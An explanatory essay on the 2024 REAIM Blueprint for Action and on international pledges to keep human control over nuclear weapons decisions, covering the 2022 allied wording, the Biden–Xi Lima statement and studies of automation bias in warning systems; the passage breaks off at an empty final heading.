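# The 2024 REAIM Blueprint for Action and human control over nuclear weapons

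## The first pledges to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, 2021 to May 2024

The REAIM Blueprint for Action is a non-binding text on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). It came out of a summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, the second in a government-led series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies, academics and civil society groups also attend. More than 60 countries endorsed it, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). One sentence in it describes human control over the use of nuclear weapons as "especially crucial". The summit matters chiefly because it extended to other countries a promise that the United States, the United Kingdom and France had made about their own arsenals two years earlier. Most of the sentence came from that promise, which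 the United States had already tried once, without success, to get other governments to sign.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Radar, sonar and infrared sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea feed early-warning systems, which detect a launch, raise the alarm and work out what kind of attack is under way. Officers assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command. Decision-support systems are software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a human decision-maker. They can suggest courses of action and set out targeting options. The leader decides, and communication links take the order to the forces.

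AI could be used at nearly every point in this chain, and in a sense it already has been. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of early warning and launch planning during the Cold War, partly to give officials more time to deliberate. Both countries found that these systems were prone to false alarms and concluded that people had to verify the data and make the launch decision. They saw a case for automated command only if the human decision-makers were physically unable to act.

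Those older systems followed fixed rules. Systems built with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, could do more, such as merging data from many sensors, distinguishing types of attack and spotting launch preparations in satellite images. But they also fail in less predictable ways, and their users often cannot trace how they reached an answer. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists false positives (alarms without an attack) and false negatives (attacks without an alarm) among the risks. Real nuclear crises are few, so developers have to rely on simulated ones for training data. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), from the Arms Control Association, gives the example of a warning algorithm that was trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, learned to rely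 on signs that mean little in practice, and so mistakes a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one.

Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person is willing to disbelieve the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. In two tabletop exercises that the European Leadership Network ran with experts from five nuclear powers, many participants relied on traditional systems instead of the AI, while younger participants were more willing to trust it. Saltini reports this as an observation and gives no counts, so it is only weak evidence.

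A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act until a person authorises it, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon definition covering weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. People later extended the phrase to warning systems and advice to presidents.

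The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. Diplomats call them the "P5" because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and "nuclear-armed states" means all nine. Everything these governments have promised about AI and nuclear launch so far is a political commitment, meaning a public promise that is not legally binding. A state that breaks one damages its reputation if others find out.

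### Four statements, 2021 and 2022

The American position began with an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In its final report, which the Arms Control Association dates to January 2021, the commission asked the US government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The chapter with this recommendation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, also urged the government to include the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public account of nuclear policy, and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. The commissioners presented this as existing policy, since nuclear use already required the president's explicit authorisation.

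They argued for public pledges by describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is worse for both because it fears what the other will do. No state gains from hair-trigger automated launch systems, but a state that suspects its rival of building one has a reason to build its own. Public pledges would weaken that reason if they reduced the suspicion. The commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilising. The argument is weakest here, because an unverifiable promise reassures mainly those already inclined to believe it. A footnote in the chapter also concedes that some leaders might hand launch authority to machines because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out the order, and that a political agreement would probably not address that motive.

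The commission held that AI should assist in NC3 with early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors, where it might filter out false detections. It wanted to reserve only the authorisation of nuclear use for humans.

Britain made the next pledge in its Defence AI Strategy of 15 June 2022, in which the Ministry of Defence promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, and "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase allows for AI in the British deterrent, and the ministry thought some uses might help by improving modelling and reducing the risk of miscalculation. It also worried about escalation at machine speed. The word "political" emphasises who holds authority over the weapons, and the pledge does not specifically address how information reaches that authority. The ministry "strongly" encouraged other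 nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

Six weeks later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the NPT Review Conference, which met in New York in August 2022. The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ...", and later texts copied this wording.

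The NSCAI had spoken of authorising the use of nuclear weapons. By including "informing", the 2022 wording also covers what shapes a leader's understanding of events, though how far back it extends is open to argument. The working paper never mentions AI. It lists the pledge seventh among nine measures for reducing nuclear risk, alongside not targeting other states and improving crisis communication. The three governments introduced the pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were recording existing practice.

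They offered the list as something the whole conference, including Russia and China, could endorse. But the same paper opens by condemning Russia's war against Ukraine and its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric and behaviour", so Russia was unlikely to endorse even one sentence from it.

In October 2022, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) made the commitment the NSCAI had asked for. "In all cases", the department wrote, the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. Earlier in the same passage, the department argued that a president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios because its sensors were redundant and its forces could survive a first strike. It kept the ability to launch while under attack but said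 it did not rely on doing so.

The same pledge could therefore constrain the United States very little and another state much more. A state that expects its forces to survive an attack has little need to hurry, and so little need to automate. But Saltini notes that fear of losing their arsenals may push governments towards launching on warning alone.

### The Political Declaration and its missing clause

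In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department tried to make the promise a rule for all states by issuing a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces its twelve guidelines in full. The second guideline repeats the 2022 wording but replaces the three allies' "we will" with "States should". DefenseScoop pointed out that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, updated a month earlier, does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, so the guideline seems to have come from the nuclear side of the American government rather than the AI side.

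Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, observed that the United States was the Declaration's only signatory, while numerous countries endorsed a less substantive "Call to Action" at the same summit. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons thought the Declaration far too weak. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, thought it restricted the US military in ways the law did not require. Depp expected at least the nuclear clause to win agreement easily, since no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches.

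On 1 November 2023 Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised Declaration, which no longer contained the clause on human control of nuclear decisions. The word "nuclear" does not appear in either of two published copies of the revised text. One is in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The other is in Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which includes a commentary; Steene is a Pentagon official who helped to develop the Declaration. Later accounts nonetheless differ on whether the clause remained, and a year afterwards the Arms Control Association described the Declaration as recommending humans "in the loop" for all nuclear decision-making.

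Ten of the twelve February guidelines survive in November as measures A to J, reordered and reworded. An eleventh, on continuing discussions, moved to a list of commitments at the end. Only the nuclear clause vanished outright. The main differences are these:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use | Nothing |
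| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Training of users | Understand what systems can and cannot do | The same, and also "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Records of how systems are built | "Auditable" | "Transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel |
| Systems that misbehave | Design them so that people can switch them off | Adopt "appropriate safeguards", with switching off as an example |
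| Further talks | A guideline, covering exports of military AI | A closing commitment, with no mention of exports |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, also compared the versions and correctly reported that the nuclear language had been deleted. He wrongly thought that the promise of further talks had gone, and he did not mention the loss of "human judgment", a second, smaller retreat on the same subject.

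Depp wrote that the clause was dropped because many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that thinks nobody should have such weapons may well be unwilling to sign a rule for their proper use. The official explanation was vaguer. Su and colleagues cite a State Department under secretary, who said at the November launch that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". The two accounts are compatible, and neither suggests that any government objected because it wanted machines to make the decision. Depp's forecast failed because states could agree with the content of the rule and still refuse to sign it, a possibility he had not considered.

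The Declaration's remaining measures apply to all military AI, so in principle they cover NC3 too. An endorsing nuclear power should test its high-consequence systems rigorously, train their users and have senior officials oversee them. The Declaration does not commit it to keeping a human at any particular step. Steene and Jenks also state that the Declaration creates no new legal obligations.

Without the clause, the list of endorsers grew quickly. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 by late November, and Su and colleagues count 58 a year later. Depp reported that, as of March 2024, India, Pakistan and Israel had neither signed nor said anything about human control of their own nuclear weapons. He called the dropped provision "orphaned" and proposed taking it up at the regular P5 meetings on nuclear issues.

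### The appeal to China and Russia

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, principal deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's arms control bureau, told an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to human control of nuclear weapons. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, adding that it would be very welcome "in a P5 context" (Reuters, *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, The News International).

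Dean's version of the pledge was narrower than the written one. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." His statement covers the decision but leaves out the written pledge's reference to "informing" it. This made the request easier to grant but less clear, since Beijing or Moscow could reasonably have asked which of the two statements it was supposed to match.

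By then China had said a fair amount about military AI but very little about its use in nuclear decisions. In a December 2021 position paper, submitted to a review conference on conventional weapons, it declared that military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony" and proposed that every state set up a mechanism to keep humans accountable. Saltini found in late 2023 that Chinese official sources stressed the human role in deciding on the use of weapons in general but had not directly addressed AI in nuclear systems, or made clear whether Beijing accepted "humans in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Policy experts, academics and some military officers in China informally agreed, however, that AI would not replace people in strategic decisions. Beijing had a different priority. At the time of Dean's appeal, Thubron noted in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*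 that it wanted the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first.

Russia had offered less. Saltini reported that all five nuclear-weapon states stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions, but the study drew on confidential expert dialogues as well as documents. Its table of where each state sees uses for AI in NC3 cites no official Russian source. Depp expected Moscow to resist a joint pledge because it "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control", but did not name any such systems. In the Arms Control Association's country-by-country list of statements, the earliest Russian entry dates from December 2024, seven months after Dean spoke.

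## The Seoul summit and the text of the Blueprint

China could have accepted the 2022 wording in full at the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul four months after Dean's appeal. It sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. The organisers did not invite Russia. The pledge still gained dozens of supporters, but Pakistan was the only new one with nuclear weapons.

### From The Hague to Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to widen a conversation that had been mostly about lethal autonomous weapons. Diplomats had discussed those weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2016, according to Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game*, published in 2025 by his institution, Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). Most military uses of AI, including those in NC3, fall outside that subject.

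The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates came, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states agreed to the resulting Call to Action, including China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

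The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) contained little to object to, and none of its 25 points mentions nuclear weapons. Supporters agreed to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They also reiterated the importance of human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer with minutes to assess a missile warning works under those constraints, but the document does not discuss how useful oversight is in such a case.

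The Netherlands then set up a Global Commission of experts to help develop norms. Regional workshops followed in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago in the first half of 2024, with an online event for Europe and North America. Harjani thinks the workshops were most important for giving smaller and poorer countries a say.

South Korea hosted the second summit that September with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's Korea Herald article *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The programme included 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition of Korean companies' products. On the second day, ministers and officials from more than 90 states set out their national positions at a roundtable, and the closing session adopted the Blueprint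 straight afterwards.

The Blueprint has no procedure for signature or ratification, although news reports often speak of countries "signing" it. It ends by inviting states to "join", and companies, universities and civil society groups to "support and associate with" it. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), dated two days after the summit, gives the official count as 61 states. Later that autumn, South Korea told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, that 63 states supported the Blueprint.

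### Who stayed away

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. The first three had written the nuclear wording, so they promised nothing new. Pakistan's endorsement was the real gain because, by Depp's account, the country had still said nothing on the question that March. China, India and Israel attended without endorsing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The Arms Control Association's list of national statements on the subject has no entry for North Korea.

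AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) report that Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia's absence from the list of endorsers therefore does not indicate what it thought of the text.

Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that roughly 30 governments sent a representative but did not back the document. Not all of them were great powers trying to keep their options open. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines endorsed it.

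Chinese officials gave no reason at the time. The day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and listed the principles it had presented there, such as prudence and "a people-centered approach". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), shows that the question came from a Chinese broadcaster and did not mention the endorsement.

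The delegation's own speech is not much more revealing. According to the state newspaper's report, Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), senior arms control official Ma Shengkun urged the major powers to avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race, and encouraged all countries to assess risks and train their personnel. The Blueprint addresses the same topics.

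Outside observers have inferred China's reasons. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to design and sees such efforts as attempts to limit its military edge. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggested that China wants to be free to compete with the United States in military AI, and added that China prefers frameworks led by the UN.

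Neither explanation is quite satisfying. China had endorsed the Call to Action at a summit run by the same two governments. The Blueprint would hardly have slowed Chinese research, since it is not binding and paragraph 12 stresses that work on responsible AI does "not hamper" research and development. Something in the new text may have been the obstacle, and the sentence on nuclear weapons, written by three Western powers, is an obvious candidate, though this is also a guess. If it is right, China probably objected to the sentence's breadth or its origin, because two months later Xi affirmed a narrower version of the principle with Biden.

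There is not even a well-developed guess about why India and Israel did not sign the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada records that they "opted not to sign" but gives no reason.

### Three parts and three commitments

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts. Paragraphs 1 to 6 deal with international peace and security. They describe both the possible benefits of military AI, such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control agreements, and its risks, which include biased data, misuse, arms races and escalation.

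Paragraphs 7 to 12 of the Blueprint cover how to put responsible AI into practice. Under them, states should follow international law and adopt national policies. Humans remain responsible for what AI systems do, and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Personnel should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. The paragraphs also encourage legal reviews, measures to build confidence between states, and exchanges of good practice.

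The remaining eight paragraphs, on future talks, call for help for developing countries, further discussion of how armed forces handle data, and a "flexible, balanced, and realistic" approach to governance. The final paragraph describes the effort as "a task of generations".

Each paragraph opens with a verb, and the verbs vary in strength. The endorsers "recognize" benefits and risks, "affirm" that AI must comply with international law and "encourage" legal reviews. Only three paragraphs begin with "commit", the strongest verb in the Blueprint. They cover further discussions about measures such as testing, training and national oversight (paragraph 10), cooperation on building up countries' expertise (paragraph 16) and continuing the dialogue (paragraph 20). In the phrase that introduces all 20 paragraphs, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to do these things, so the text, read literally,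 only invites stakeholders to make these commitments.

### Paragraph 5

The Blueprint addresses human control over nuclear weapons at the end of paragraph 5. It uses most of that paragraph to stress the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and to emphasize that AI should support disarmament and arms control. It then calls human control "especially crucial" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

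The Blueprint copies the 2022 wording exactly from "maintain human control" to "nuclear weapons employment". It keeps the word "informing", so its endorsers accepted the broad version of the pledge. AFP's quotation of the sentence omitted the words from "critical" to "decisions", which left a pledge of human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear use, more than anyone had agreed to.

The Blueprint changed the grammar around the words it copied. The allies' "we will" had already become "States should" in the American draft of 2023. The Blueprint calls it crucial to maintain human control but does not specify who should maintain it. One innocent explanation is that nearly all the endorsers have no nuclear weapons, and a state such as Sweden cannot commit itself to controlling an arsenal it does not have. But the drafters could have included a commitment by the nuclear-armed endorsers,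 and they did not. Without an explicit promise, a critic who wanted to hold Pakistan to paragraph 5 would have to make the reasonable argument that a government that calls something crucial has promised to do it.

The other change is the addition of "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" at the end of the sentence. In diplomatic drafting, "without prejudice" means that agreeing to one thing does not weaken a position on another. A government can therefore call for human control of nuclear weapons without conceding that anyone should have them. This meets the objection that, by Depp's account, had led to the removal of the same clause on human control from the Political Declaration a year earlier. The addition is probably why the clause survived this time, though that is an inference from the wording. It required no concession from the nuclear-armed endorsers,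 since the goal is "ultimate" and has no date.

The standard is lower for every other kind of military AI. Paragraph 9(e) requires "appropriate human involvement" in development, deployment and use, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control" when armed forces use force. It therefore requires only appropriate measures that relate to control, rather than control itself. A government could argue that a drone which picks its own targets under human supervision meets this test, but it would have a much harder time arguing that a launch system built the same way meets paragraph 5. The difference explains the "especially" in "especially crucial", and it suggests that governments could agree on firm language about nuclear weapons partly because they did not have to accept it for the weapons they expect to use. Paragraph 9(e) does, however, restore the idea of human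 judgement, which the United States had cut from its own Declaration in 2023.

Although the Blueprint calls human control in the nuclear chain especially crucial, paragraph 4 omits NC3 from its list of "high impact applications" that deserve particular attention from policymakers. The list names AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It is open-ended, since it gives only what such applications "could include", and one might stretch "decision-support systems for combat operations" to cover advice on a nuclear strike. Early warning is harder to fit in. Perhaps the drafters thought that the next paragraph covered nuclear matters.

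The text also lacks the means to apply paragraph 5. It does not define "human control" or "involvement", or explain how to decide which actions are "critical". It does not require endorsers to report what they do. The word "verification" appears twice, once for the idea that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and once as a technical check that armed forces might run on their own systems. Neither would let one state find out whether another keeps people in its launch procedures. Without definitions, it would be hard to identify a violation, and AFP observed that the document sets out no penalty for one.

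### Reception

The organisers presented the Blueprint as progress towards something firmer. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and that "now we are getting more towards action". But he wrote on X that there were "no principles and agreements yet", although the summit had adopted a page of principles. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, called the document a collective achievement and said the next job was to turn its principles into concrete actions.

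Harjani doubted that this would happen. He considered the nuclear sentence one of the three most promising points in the text and a sign of growing consensus, but argued that endorsers had no "skin in the game". The Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no money and no institution to carry it forward. He proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and a larger role for the Global Commission, paid for by the endorsing states.

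These would be sensible ways to spread legal reviews or good data practices. They would do less for paragraph 5, where progress depends mainly on the states that hold nuclear weapons. A working group under Kenya or Singapore has no access to any state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Most endorsers have no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by accepting the paragraph. Those that do have them would have to do the work among themselves, and they had not begun. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, pointed out that the five nuclear-weapon states sponsor a long-running expert dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but that it does not cover AI. SIPRI (2025) complained that AI had advanced quickly while ideas for governing it in nuclear systems still centred on keeping a human in the loop.

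Herman was more dismissive and said that deterrence restrains adversaries better than agreements do. In his view, a rival that builds automated weapons should know that others can use the same kind against it. Whatever its merits on the battlefield, this is poor advice for nuclear launch systems, because answering automation with automation is the race that the NSCAI hoped public pledges would prevent.

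Defenders of the Blueprint's mild text mainly argued that a stricter one would have had fewer supporters. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who called the document "an incremental step forward", saw a very high risk that moving "too fast, too soon" would discourage many countries from taking part. Brekelmans said that "we will never have the whole world on board".

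The endorsement figures only modestly support this defence. The number of endorsers rose from 57 to 61 between the two summits, but China dropped out, so mild wording did not keep the country that mattered most. It may well have helped to bring in Pakistan and to hold together a group in which nuclear powers and countries opposed to nuclear weapons accepted the same sentence, which the United States had failed to achieve in 2023. But even an inclusive process can settle little about nuclear launch without Russia. That autumn, South Korea and the Netherlands took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where Russia and China both have a vote.

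## The Biden–Xi statement and what "human control" covers

Two months after China declined to endorse the Blueprint, Xi Jinping agreed to a shorter version of its sentence on nuclear weapons. He met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside an Asia-Pacific economic summit, when Biden had nine weeks left in office. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Blueprint also covers the actions that inform and execute that decision, which the Lima statement omits.

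### The Lima meeting

Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. The White House wrote that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The sentence on human control over nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and officials later connected it to the subject.

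*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the main readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same nuclear sentence as the American readout. It says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the American text says "affirmed". It leaves out the sentence about prudence in military AI, which the ministry's spokesperson published about three and a half hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The two governments therefore published matching versions of both points, though China gave the one on military AI less prominence.

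The agreement grew out of the presidents' previous summit, at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where they decided to work together on AI safety and risk. Over the next year their governments held talks on AI and co-sponsored each other's resolutions on it at the UN General Assembly. According to the White House transcript, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside," but he gave little detail about the negotiation.

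Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan replied that he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He called human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons "a good place to start" because it was so straightforward. On this account, the agreement mattered mostly as a first step, since it ruled out something neither side was planning. Sullivan also said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it forward.

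Some of the coverage made the statement sound firmer than it was. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it a big victory for Biden and wrote that the two powers had agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders had affirmed the need for human control, which is slightly weaker than promising to maintain it. Still, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the nuclear sentence the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the one from Woodside.

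### Why China agreed

China has not explained why it accepted in Lima what it had not endorsed in Seoul. Dawn reported that the foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, he answered, "I can't speak to their decision-making." The explanations that follow are therefore inferences.

The most likely explanation is that the narrower wording suited China better. A promise about "informing" a nuclear decision would apply to early warning, which China is expanding with new radars and satellites. In SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report American claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing before the attacker's warheads land. They also quote Yang Chengjun, a retired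 senior colonel in China's missile force, who put the country's reaction time at "within a few minutes". They add that nobody has yet linked AI directly to this build-up. But if China is working to react within minutes, it has a reason not to make promises about how warnings will reach its leaders.

China may also have preferred the setting in Lima, where it was one of only two parties to the negotiation. In the Chinese readout, Xi urged the two countries to "treat each other as equals" and named AI as a field for cooperation. The setting cannot be the whole explanation, because China had endorsed the Call to Action at the Hague summit. Timing could have played a part too. Both presidents wanted calm during the American transition, and they could agree on this point while giving up almost nothing.

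The wording, the forum and the political moment all changed between September and November, so the episode cannot show which of them mattered most.

### One false alarm under two wordings

On 26 September 1983, a partly automated Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because it showed only five missiles, and he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with so few. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. Sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

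Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. He helped decide what the Soviet leadership would hear, so his role was entirely in the "informing" stage.

Suppose the Soviet Union had put an AI system between the satellites and its commanders. The system classifies the signal as an attack, with a probability of 90 per cent, and ranks three responses: launch before the missiles land, put the forces on alert, or wait for ground radar to confirm the warning.

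The Biden–Xi wording would permit all of this. It would also permit the Soviet Union to remove Petrov and send the machine's assessment straight to the leadership, since a human would still decide whether to launch. The 2022 wording would probably forbid removing him, because few actions are more critical to informing a launch decision than reporting an attack. But the pledge does not define "human control and involvement", so a government could claim to satisfy it with a technician who watches the data feed and can interrupt it.

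The ranked list is harder to judge. The leader chooses freely, but only from options that software has selected and ranked. If officers approved the ranking method years earlier, it is unclear whether that would count as human control under the 2022 wording. Because there are no agreed definitions, the table below can give only the most natural reading of each text.

| What the system does | 2022 wording | Biden–Xi wording |
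|---|---|---|
| Classifies a warning, which an officer checks before passing it on | Permits | Permits |
| Sends the warning straight to the leadership | Probably forbids | Permits |
| Dismisses an alarm that no person then sees | Probably forbids | Permits |
| Ranks responses, from which the leader chooses | Unclear | Permits |
| Carries out the leader's launch order with no crew involved | Forbids | Permits |
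| Launches if it detects an attack, because a leader authorised this in advance | Forbids | Unclear |
| Launches with no human authorisation | Forbids | Forbids |

The sixth row shows a gap in the Lima statement, which does not specify when a person has to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who switches on an automatic system in peacetime has, in a sense, made that decision. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, whereas the US pledge of October 2022 includes decisions to stop using them.

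Nothing in either readout suggests that Biden and Xi meant human control to include a human check on the information behind a decision. The Lima statement could be read that broadly, since a leader who acts on a false picture of events is arguably not in control of the decision. It would then mean nearly the same as the three allies' wording, but the allies would have had no need for the words "informing and executing".

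### Trusting the machine

Petrov's second reason for doubt, that the system was new, would not have lasted. After some years of reliable service, an officer at the same desk might well have believed its warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate warning software could therefore make officers less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

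*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, tested a situation modelled on Petrov's. The 113 participants had one minute and 45 seconds for each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and chose whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done in the scenario, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

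Among the people whose AI had been right every time, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI advice. One obvious mistake by the AI in the earlier rounds reduced the launch rate to 9.1 per cent, about the same as without AI.

The experiment was small. The percentages represent about a dozen launches in the first group and three or four in each of the others, and two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants may have deferred to confident advice from any source.

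Military training might make a difference. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

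The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still going on, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education helped to calibrate their trust, but stress that they cannot prove it.

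A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. People have more reason to take advice when they are guessing than when they can see the answer for themselves. A warning officer facing thousands of signals that only software can combine may be closer to the civilians' position.

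Soldiers can also trust a machine too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If this reluctance grows with the stakes, it is reassuring about nuclear weapons, but it would also lead officers to ignore a correct all-clear. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

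None of these experiments put real commanders in a real nuclear crisis, and their results differ on which way people err. The results do all show that trust depends on what people have been told about a system and what they have seen it do, and governments can influence both.

Time pressure makes checking harder, whatever people's biases. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. A person would have time to approve the AI's conclusion in those seconds, but hardly any time to check it.

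### AI in US nuclear forces

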